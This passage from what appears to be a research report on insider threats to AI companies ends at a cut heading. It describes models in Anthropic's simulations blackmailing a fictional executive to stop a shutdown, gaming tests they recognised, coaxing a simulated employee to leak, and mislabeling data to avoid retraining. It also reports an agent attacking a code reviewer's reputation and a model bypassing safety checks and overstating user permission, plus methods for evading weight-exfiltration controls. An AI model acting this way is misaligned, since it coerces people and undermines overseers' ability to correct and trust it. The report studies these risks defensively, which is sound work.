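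One of his former colleagues sent him more information while she was applying to KPMG, then joined the firm too. A third official, whom the regulator had passed over for promotion, was also hoping for a job at KPMG. He leaked lists of planned inspections in 2016 and 2017 while still at the regulator. KPMG staff used the 2016 list to go back over audits before the inspectors arrived.

This could happen without cash bribes because the inspectors specialized in auditing, so the firms they inspected were also their most likely next employers. An inspector in that position has a reason to please the firm even if nobody there suggests it.

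The scheme ended in February 2017, after a KPMG partner learned in advance that the regulator would inspect one of her audits and reported this to the firm. KPMG dismissed several people, including the head of its US audit business. In 2019 it admitted the facts and paid $50 million in a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission that also covered staff cheating on training exams. Prosecutors also won criminal convictions, but these did not last. The main ones relied on the view that a government agency's confidential plans were "property" under the fraud laws, which an appeals court rejected in an unrelated case in 2022.

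In AI, the close equivalent of a leaked list of inspections would be a leaked set of evaluation questions. A developer that knew exactly which questions an outside evaluator would ask could train its model to do well on them. Even an accurate report of the test results would then mislead readers about the model.

### XZ Utils: wearing down a volunteer

XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, included on most computers that run the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin had maintained it for more than a decade as an unpaid hobby. Anyone could suggest a change, but Collin decided which to accept, so he was the reviewer for software on millions of machines.

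In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small, useful improvements. The next spring, other accounts began complaining on its mailing list that Collin was slow. One, using the name Jigar Kumar, wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, that this was a hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Another account expressed sympathy and suggested he hand over some of the work.

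By early 2023 Jia Tan could add code and publish new versions without Collin. That summer Jia Tan persuaded the maintainers of a Google-run service that tests free software for bugs to switch off a feature for XZ Utils that might have exposed the planned backdoor. Jia Tan released a version with the backdoor in February 2024. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on a server over the internet.

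Part of the malicious code was disguised as test files. The instructions that activated it were only in the packaged release, so someone who read just the public code would have missed them. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the main releases that most servers use.

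Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan. The evidence that the complaining accounts were fake is circumstantial. They had almost no history elsewhere, they all pushed for the same outcome, and they stopped posting once Jia Tan had control. Many researchers suspect a state because the operation took patience, with about two and a half years between the first contribution and the backdoor.

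Burkett's stages of recruitment fit the case only in part. There was a long period of favours and growing trust, but Collin never agreed to do anything wrong and didn't know there was a plot. The attackers only needed him to be tired enough to accept help.

### Boeing: pressure from the employer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of Boeing's own engineers to do much of the checking. Boeing pays these engineers, promotes them and can lay them off, but they act for the government when they approve a design or an aircraft.

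After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a committee of the House of Representatives obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. In it, 39% of the authorised engineers who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's roughly 1,400 authorised staff. About a third of those interviewed described pressure or other obstacles to their independence.

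"Undue pressure" can cover anything from a threat to an irritable email. The 32 interviews are a small sample, and neither survey established that any particular approval was wrong or that pressure caused the crashes. But the 2016 survey suggests that formal complaints at Boeing would have understated the problem, since more than a quarter of the engineers were nervous about making one.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for several alleged violations. One allegation was that an employee outside Boeing's certification unit had pressed one of the unit's members to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, even though the member had found that the aircraft didn't comply with the rules.

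By that time Boeing had already reorganised the unit to protect its members. An expert panel that reported to the FAA in 2024 thought the new structure was better but still left room for retaliation, particularly through pay and the ranking used to choose whom to lay off. A manager who controls both can pressure employees without threatening them.

### What made these reviewers vulnerable

| Weakness | Where it appeared | Nearest equivalent in AI |
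|---|---|---|
| One person could decide alone | Amazon appeals; XZ Utils releases | An engineer who can approve a change to training data alone |
| Low pay compared with the value of the decision | Some of Amazon's support staff | Data raters at outside firms |
| Fatigue, with nobody to share the work | XZ Utils | Staff reviewing large amounts of AI-written code |
| Hope of a job with the organisation under review | The regulator's staff who helped KPMG | Outside evaluators who would like to work at an AI company |
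| Dependence on the current employer | Boeing | Internal safety evaluators shortly before a launch |
| Need for repeat business | Company-paid auditors in general | Auditors who want the developer's next contract |

These weaknesses call for different remedies. A second approver could have stopped many of the reinstatements at Amazon and might have caught the backdoor in XZ Utils, but would have helped less at Boeing, where the same employer could have pressured both approvers. Higher pay might have made Amazon's support staff harder to bribe, but it would have done little for Collin, who was overworked and had no colleagues.

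The KPMG and Boeing cases also differ from the usual insider threat because the pressure came from the organisation under review, which wanted a favourable result, rather than from an outside enemy. A company's security team looks for spies and thieves. It is unlikely to treat a vice-president who wants a product released quickly as a threat, and it may report to that vice-president.

The XZ Utils case shows that AI companies also have to worry about people who have never worked for them. These companies build on a lot of free software, and volunteers decide what goes into it. An attacker could reach a company's systems through one of those volunteers without approaching any employee.

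### Internal evaluators and launch dates

Safety evaluators inside an AI company are in much the same position as Boeing's engineers, except that no regulator has appointed them. Their employer pays them, often partly in shares that may gain value after a successful launch. An evaluator who finds a serious problem in the last week before a release is asking colleagues to discard months of planning.

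OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the best-known example of this kind of pressure. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the model's safety testing into about a week to meet the launch date. Staff received invitations to a launch party before the tests had established that the model was safe to release. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners on safety.

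The account comes from unnamed sources, and nobody has alleged that a manager told an evaluator what to conclude. But a short deadline can have a similar effect. An evaluator with one week runs fewer tests than one with two months, finds fewer problems, and can honestly report having found few. There may be no improper instruction to refuse or report, and legal protection for evaluators who object varies by jurisdiction.

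### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Outside auditors are supposed to be free of these pressures. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models themselves, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

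The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is one of the six companies.

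The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Stan points out that companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards for the controls the auditor will examine.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord as asking for independent assessments of whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Weak controls can meet that standard, so an auditor could give a company a good report without forming a view on whether its models are safe to release.

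### What "independent" means

The accord requires the auditor to be independent, but according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), it doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors, or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai thinks a company could keep its promise by hiring a firm that helped design the controls under review, or by leaving the biggest risks out of the auditor's instructions. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the accord does have the gaps Desai describes.

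The most detailed proposals for filling this gap come from evaluators. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar AI companies from owning or governing the organisations that evaluate them, and bar those organisations from doing other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Payment could not depend on the findings. Evaluators would have editorial control of their reports and direct access to the board, and could publish after a time-limited process to remove sensitive details. Companies would also have to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and arrange funding that continues even after an unflattering report.

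The forum also has a formal standard, AEF-1, which some evaluators have begun to use. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious gaps. Its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting work and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake in them but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator whose sister runs the AI company he is assessing. Halfway through the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary, and he fears he won't be invited to do the next evaluation if his report is critical.

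The story is a caricature, but its job offer resembles what happened with KPMG. The prospect of work there was enough for some of the regulator's staff to pass on its confidential inspection plans. AI evaluation is a small field, and people often move between companies and evaluators. A standard that ignores pending job offers leaves out one of the best-documented ways of corrupting an inspector.

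Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they have assessed would close much of that gap. It would also make evaluation a less attractive career for people AI companies are eager to hire.

### Should the developer pay?

One argument for company-paid auditors is that an AI company is likely to show more to an auditor it has chosen and signed a confidentiality agreement with than to a stranger. The company can decide who sees its unreleased models, internal logs and training records, and no American law gives outside evaluators a general right to them.

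Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor already working inside the company can start on a new model immediately, while a public body might still be arranging a contract when the model's successor comes out.

Reviewers can also depend on companies for expertise. The FAA defended its reliance on Boeing's engineers partly by citing their expertise. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Few people outside the AI companies know how to test a frontier model, and many of those who do already sell their services to the companies. For example, *AI Security Priorities* consulted experts who ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the most important priorities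 in AI security, and three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that audits AI developers. The paper discloses this at length, and RAND gave the disclosure to the peer reviewers so that they could look for bias.

An auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee has a reason to go easy on that client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested this effect in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were above it.

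In an experiment with 473 factories, researchers changed the auditing rules for about half. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit. The factories they audited also polluted less.

This is much stronger evidence than a few scandals, because the researchers randomly assigned factories to the new rules. But they changed several things together, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of who pays, and the repeat measurements may explain much of the result. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. Two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about a model, which makes a biased one harder to detect.

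Even if an evaluator refuses developers' money, people may question its neutrality because of its other funders. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators over their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded a lot of AI safety research.

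A more promising compromise would let the companies pay but stop each one from picking its own auditor. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American stockbrokers fund that organisation through fees, but a broker can't replace its examiner with a friendlier one. A body run by the largest AI companies could still be too lenient with all of them.

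Accounting has a more modest version. Since 2002, American law has required an independent committee of a public company's board, rather than its managers, to hire the auditor. It also bans the auditor from selling the client most kinds of consulting, and makes members of the audit team wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs there. The accord already asks for a board committee. Giving that committee the power to choose, pay and dismiss the auditor would cost very little, and would take the decision away from the executives whose launch the auditor might delay.

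Giving evaluators better access can also make them targets for people trying to steal a company's secrets. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have access equivalent to that of a company's own highly privileged employees. Evaluators need something like this to do their job properly, but it would make them insiders under CISA's definition, and they often work for small organisations with modest security budgets. A spy who found OpenAI's staff too well protected might try its auditor's staff instead. Hiring several auditors, as the forum recommends, makes it harder to buy a false report but also gives a thief more people to approach.

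### Has anyone bribed an AI reviewer?

No one is publicly known to have bribed a safety evaluator, a release approver or an outside auditor of an AI company. As with other insiders, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that bribery is rare.

The closest public example involves undisclosed funding. In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI produced FrontierMath, a test of AI models made up of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch did not say so publicly until December, when OpenAI announced a record score. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and apologised for not being more open. Nobody has shown that the score was false or that the money was a bribe. But people who read about the result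 had thought FrontierMath was an independent test, and had no way of knowing that OpenAI had paid for it.

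## Could an AI system blackmail or persuade the people who review it?

In simulations in 2025, several leading AI models blackmailed a fictional employee in at least 80% of trials. Newer models do so far less often on the same tests, although some of them recognise the tests. Outside simulations, the best-documented case of an AI agent pressuring a reviewer is an attack on a volunteer's reputation, which isn't blackmail. There is firmer evidence that chatbots can persuade people, and Google dismissed one of its own testers after he advocated on a chatbot's behalf.

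### Why some researchers count models as insiders

Most definitions of an insider refer to a person. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that these definitions work just as well with "entity" in place of "person".

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that AI models now have the kind of authorised access that makes a person an insider. The US Department of War runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. In tests, models have also leaked information, sabotaged work and lied about what they had done. The definition of an insider doesn't require malice, so an organisation can treat a model as one without first deciding whether it has intentions.

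Many American insider-threat rules apply only to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes built on them may not cover AI models. The memorandum recommends that the US government close this gap by testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring both fail. It also recommends defining in advance what behaviour would lead to a model losing its access.

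The memorandum goes too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Many copies of a model can work at once, all with the same flaw. But *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) points out that an agency can pause, copy and question a model in ways it can't with an officer. Both works are about government, but the argument applies at least as well to AI companies, where agents already do much of the research.

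### The simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, its term for harmful actions that an AI agent takes against its organisation's wishes. In the best-known scenario, described by Graves, researchers gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that Kyle, an executive, was having an affair and planned to switch the model off at 5 p.m. Claude wrote to Kyle that "all relevant parties" would receive details of the affair if he went ahead. It told him, "Cancel the 5pm wipe," and said the information would then stay confidential.

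Kyle is in the same position as a reviewer because he decides whether the model keeps running, although he isn't called one in the story.

Anthropic tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, according to EMARKETER's *GenAI agents will lie, threaten, and harm if they fear replacement*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 80% of the time. VentureBeat reports that models leaked sensitive defence blueprints in other scenarios, and in the most extreme ones took actions that could have led to someone's death.

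### Were the tests rigged?

The scenarios were contrived, since few real inboxes contain both the time of a planned shutdown and proof that the person responsible is having an affair. Anthropic had already run a version of the test on Claude Opus 4 before releasing the model. Fortune (2025) reported that the company designed the scenario to leave the model two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. Anthropic said that the model generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself when it had any.

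The model may also have been imitating fiction. Its training text includes decades of stories about computers that resist being switched off, and an email about a 5 p.m. shutdown reads like the start of one.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had limited the models' choices, but according to a June report in Fortune (2025), they said the consistent behavior across different developers' models pointed to a more fundamental risk than a quirk of one company's methods. A threat would also be dangerous even if the model were imitating fiction, because it would still frighten the person who received it.

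The study is good evidence that models can blackmail people, because they picked out damaging information from ordinary correspondence and wrote a usable threat without anyone asking them to. It can't be used to estimate how often a model would do this in a real office, because the 96% rate comes from a scenario with two options.

### Why the rates fell

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training was mostly chat conversations, which hadn't taught the model how to behave when it could send emails and use other tools. In those settings it fell back on patterns from its pre-training data, including science fiction. In one scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

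Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. In a separate experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have.

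A low blackmail rate on a test can still be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in unfamiliar situations Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 scored well partly because its preparation matched the test, as with the KPMG audits that staff fixed after seeing the inspection list.

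Models can also recognise that they are in a test. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full blackmail results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like an evaluation, according to its system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), quoted in Willison (2025). When researchers later suppressed the internal signals by which Sonnet 4.5 represented being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). That is far below 96%, but it means some of the apparent improvement depended on the model recognising the test.

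Evidence from everyday use is more reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the company monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found no overtly malicious actions. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model tried to finish the user's task by working around safety checks or starting helper agents with permission checks disabled, and it sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. Exaggerating a user's permission is much less serious than blackmail, but it could mislead a reviewer who relies on the agent's account of what someone has approved.

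### How a model might persuade a colleague

Lynch and colleagues ran new simulations on 2026 models from six developers. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an office assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. Atlas found old test results suggesting that the company was about to overstate how well a new model resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards. It raised this with the staff responsible and then with the company's leaders, who told it they were confident in the result.

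After the launch, the employee in charge of the tests resigned and the old results disappeared. Atlas tried to email an outside audit team, but the company's systems blocked the message. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who feared losing her career. It sent her evidence, told her that people at other companies were relying on the false claim, and promised her every document it had if she chose to act. It also warned her about the risks and wrote, "I'm not asking you to be a whistleblower." Eventually, it drafted the innocent-looking question that she posted to researchers at other companies.

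This resembles how a case officer develops an agent. Atlas offered support, created a sense of urgency and made the final step look small. But it had no hidden employer, its concern was legitimate, and Jenny contacted it several times on her own initiative. Because each message seemed reasonable by itself, Lynch and colleagues could not reliably score this behaviour automatically or say how often it occurs. They did count how often models themselves sent confidential material outside the company, which was rare. The highest figure was 3 of 20 runs, for Claude Opus 4.7.

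Another AI model played Jenny, a part the researchers had written. The simulation therefore shows what a model might say to a worried employee, but not whether a real employee would act as Jenny did. Anthropic had the same problem when it tested Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored high enough to raise concern about harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

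Researchers have tested less dramatic kinds of persuasion on real people. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a human. A safety evaluator looking at a failed test has better grounds for holding firm than someone debating a social question with a stranger for ten minutes. But an AI assistant that has worked with the evaluator for months would have far more information about them than GPT-4 had about its opponents.

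### People who took a chatbot's side

The closest real case of a reviewer acting on a chatbot's behalf came in 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing the company's LaMDA chatbot for discriminatory language and hate speech when he came to believe that it was sentient. He said that LaMDA asked him for a lawyer, so he invited a lawyer to his home to talk to the chatbot. He also published transcripts of his conversations with it. Google called his claims unfounded and dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules.

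There is no evidence that LaMDA was pursuing a goal, and Lemoine had been asking it about sentience, which makes a chatbot more likely to talk as if it were sentient. But a system much weaker than today's still led a professional tester to break his employer's rules out of belief, a classic motive for insiders.

Users' attachment to a model can also influence a company from outside. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. The users seem to have acted on their own feelings, not at the chatbot's request, but their attachment helped reverse a decision about which model stayed in service, the same kind of decision Kyle faced in the simulation.

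### A real attack on a code reviewer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who reviews code for matplotlib, free charting software that people download about 130 million times a month. The project was receiving so many poor AI-written contributions that it required any new code to involve a human who understood the changes. In February 2026 Shambaugh rejected a contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him explaining that he considered the rejection routine.

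The agent responded by publishing a 1,100-word article attacking Shambaugh. His account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), describes the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. This was coercion through damage to his reputation rather than blackmail, because the agent published its accusations immediately instead of offering to keep them quiet.

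Our knowledge of how far the agent acted by itself depends on the word of an anonymous man who later said he had been running it. He said he neither asked for the article nor read it before it went online, and Shambaugh believes him. But The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he had given the agent a personality file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. He also left it running for six days after the article appeared. About a quarter of commenters on the dispute took the agent's side.

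The attack resembles the XZ Utils case, in which several accounts, probably fake, wore down another volunteer. Whoever ran those accounts spent more than two years on the operation. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, says he typically sent it short messages such as "Respond how you want."

Anthropic has described four other real incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. It found three of them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, but the search missed the fourth. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Such cases weaken the assumption that a model's actions in a test have no effects outside it, though they aren't evidence that a model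 would blackmail a reviewer.

### Which human safeguards carry over

Limiting a model's access to private data makes blackmail harder, just as it does for a human extortionist. Claude could threaten Kyle only because it could read the emails about his affair. An assistant that schedules experiments does not need personnel files or private messages. Limiting its access would also protect staff from each other. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. Data limits would have protected Shambaugh less, because his record as a volunteer developer was already public.

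A second reviewer also helps, since threatening one person is no longer enough to secure approval. But a second AI reviewer may share the first one's bias, which can arise without any bribe or threat. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time, compared with 17% when told that the opposite label would be penalised.

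OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was wrong in only 11% of cases under the first condition. The researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is a more reliable reviewer in general. Still, it is some reason to get the second opinion from a human or another developer's model. Giving the reviewer an explicit option to decline also helped, reducing Mythos Preview's wrong labels to about 4%.

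Staff also need to be able to report a threat without being punished for what it reveals. Kyle has a strong reason to give in if his company would dismiss him over the affair. If he can report the email safely, the company can cut off the model's access within minutes, which it could not do to a criminal abroad.

Pay, prosecution and background checks help protect against human insiders, but they don't work on an AI model. A higher salary gives an employee more to lose, but a model has no salary. The threat of prison can't deter a model, although the person who runs it may face prosecution if anyone can identify them. A model also has no debts, past employers or criminal record for an investigator to check. The nearest substitute for a background check is testing before deployment, which is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested. Graves compares such a model to Aldrich Ames,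 who passed his polygraphs, and recommends checking models again throughout their use, as agencies do with cleared staff. Models would need rechecking after every significant update, because the new version may not behave like the one that passed.

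## Which access and approval controls still work when one person is corrupted?

A company can't count on finding every recruited insider, so some of its controls have to hold even when a trusted person is working for someone else. The most reliable ones leave no decision to a single person. For example, nobody can copy the model weights alone, and a corrupt reviewer can't choose which requests to approve. These controls can protect weights well, but they do much less to protect algorithmic insights, which people carry in their heads, and even less when the corrupt person is senior enough to override them.

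### Where insiders enter RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report describes five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers of the corresponding grade. SL2 consists of ordinary security practices, applied thoroughly. The company keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, encrypts them and logs who uses them, but the whole development team may have access. RAND notes that SL2 does not address insider threats, although they are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from a company's compliance with SL2 what one bribed engineer could do.

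SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. Many researchers need to use the weights every day, but few need to read them, and anyone who can open the weights as a file can copy them. RAND suggests three ways to let people work with the weights without being able to open the file.

One control is a hardened interface, a small set of functions that the security team has checked for abuse. A researcher might send in text and get text back, or send in the numbers needed for a training step and get back only the results. These functions are hard to design safely. Even if a function returns only one of the model's weights per request, a short program could collect all of them by calling it repeatedly.

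Another option is to let researchers run any code they like on a server that releases very little data. The last option is an isolated room where researchers can do what they want with the weights on computers that have no outside connection. They can't bring storage devices in or out, so they leave with only what they can remember or write down.

RAND also limits how many people have each kind of access. At SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code on an output-limited server, 50 may use an isolated room, and 20 may make copies of the weights. Their permissions expire unless someone renews them. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, such as one for a new data centre.

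Multi-party authorisation requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action. At SL3 it applies to changes to sensitive code, including the code that guards the weights. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the rule with a "force submit" option or by editing the files directly. An insider who is allowed to skip the second approval in an emergency can falsely claim an emergency.

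SL4 is meant to withstand most state operations, so it moves several protections from software into hardware. The company limits how much data can leave the weights' storage, for example by using low-capacity cables, and keeps logs on equipment that doesn't allow editing. Guards and electronic locks prevent any one or two people from entering the storage area without further approval. At least 24 hours must pass between proposing and approving a change to the code around the weights, so that other staff can see it and object. The delay helps against an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers and wants to propose and approve a change overnight.

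At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside tamper-proof devices that can run the model but can't output its weights. Nobody, however trusted, works with the system alone. If staff lose an encryption key, there is no backup route to the data, so nobody can be bribed or threatened into opening one. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, partly because suitable devices didn't exist.

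### How much time does an output limit buy?

Weights are large, so a slow connection can protect them. If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, a thief could move them in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. One of RAND's examples sets a far stricter limit of 400 kilobytes an hour.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
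|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 93 days | 285 years |
| Compressed copy of the weights | 250 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 23 days | 71 years |
| One-page description of an insight | 3 kilobytes | Almost instantly | 0.02 seconds | 27 seconds |

A thief doesn't need the original weights, because a compressed copy may be enough. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a version with 4 bits per weight can work reasonably well. In some models, a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore recommends setting limits as though the full set of weights were at least ten times smaller than it is.

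No practical limit on connection speed prevents someone from leaking a single page. A connection so slow that the full weights would take nearly three centuries to transfer could still send the page in under half a minute, and an employee who has read the page can leak it without the connection.

Even for weights, the limit only gives the company time to notice. Google took about 18 months to detect Linwei Ding's uploads, long enough for a thief sending data at a steady 1 megabit per second to copy the 1-terabyte model nearly six times. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a portable drive, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant, so SL4 bans digital devices in and around the storage area.

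RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly allowance of 1 gigabyte, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. One corrupt researcher would need more than 20 years to take the 250-gigabyte copy, but 50 working together, or one attacker controlling all 50 accounts, would need five months. The allowance protects well against one person but gets weaker with every accomplice. It also doesn't fit RAND's other example, a total output of less than 1% of the weights per year, because 50 full allowances add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a 1-terabyte model.

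Output limits don't help against tampering, because the attacker is putting something in. Banerjee and Aarne point out that nobody has drawn up security levels for tampering comparable to RAND's for theft. The measures they propose for a developer's computer systems include strict access controls and logs that nobody can alter. One SL3 measure also helps against tampering. The company keeps a read-only master copy of its security software and regularly compares it with the running software. A mismatch may reveal an unapproved change, but a change that a corrupt reviewer approved will be in the master copy too.

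### Twenty reviewers, one of them corrupt

Suppose 20 people at a company can approve changes to its training data, and one of them takes bribes. An accomplice elsewhere in the company submits a change that any honest reviewer would refuse.

If the accomplice can pick the corrupt reviewer, the change is certain to go through. Many software teams allow this, since the author of a change usually asks a colleague who knows the code. If a computer picks at random from 20 reviewers, one of whom is corrupt, the chance falls to 5%. But the accomplice can try again, and if nobody notices the refusals, the chance that at least one of ten attempts reaches the corrupt reviewer is 1 − (19/20)¹⁰, or about 40%.

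If the company instead requires approval from two different reviewers, both picked at random, one corrupt reviewer can't get the change through alone. Two corrupt reviewers succeed only if the computer picks both of them. With 20 reviewers, there are 190 possible pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), so the chance is 1 in 190.

| Approval rule | One corrupt reviewer | Two corrupt reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Requester picks one reviewer | 100% | 100% |
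| One random reviewer | 5% | 10% |
| One random reviewer, ten unnoticed tries | 40% | 65% |
| Requester picks two reviewers | 0% | 100% |
| Two random reviewers | 0% | 0.5% |
| Two random reviewers, ten unnoticed tries | 0% | 5% |

Requiring a second approval stops one corrupt reviewer, no matter who picks the reviewers. Random selection matters once two reviewers are corrupt. An attacker who can choose the reviewers is certain to succeed after bribing two of the 20, but if the two are picked at random, the attacker would have to bribe 15 to have a better-than-even chance on a single try.

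Choosing reviewers at random works best with a large pool, and research teams often don't have one. If two people in a pool of 20 are corrupt, the chance that two randomly chosen reviewers are both corrupt is 1 in 190. If only three people understand a piece of training code and two of them are corrupt, the chance is 1 in 3. The company could add reviewers from other teams, but someone who doesn't understand the change may approve it on trust.

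### Why two approvers may count as one

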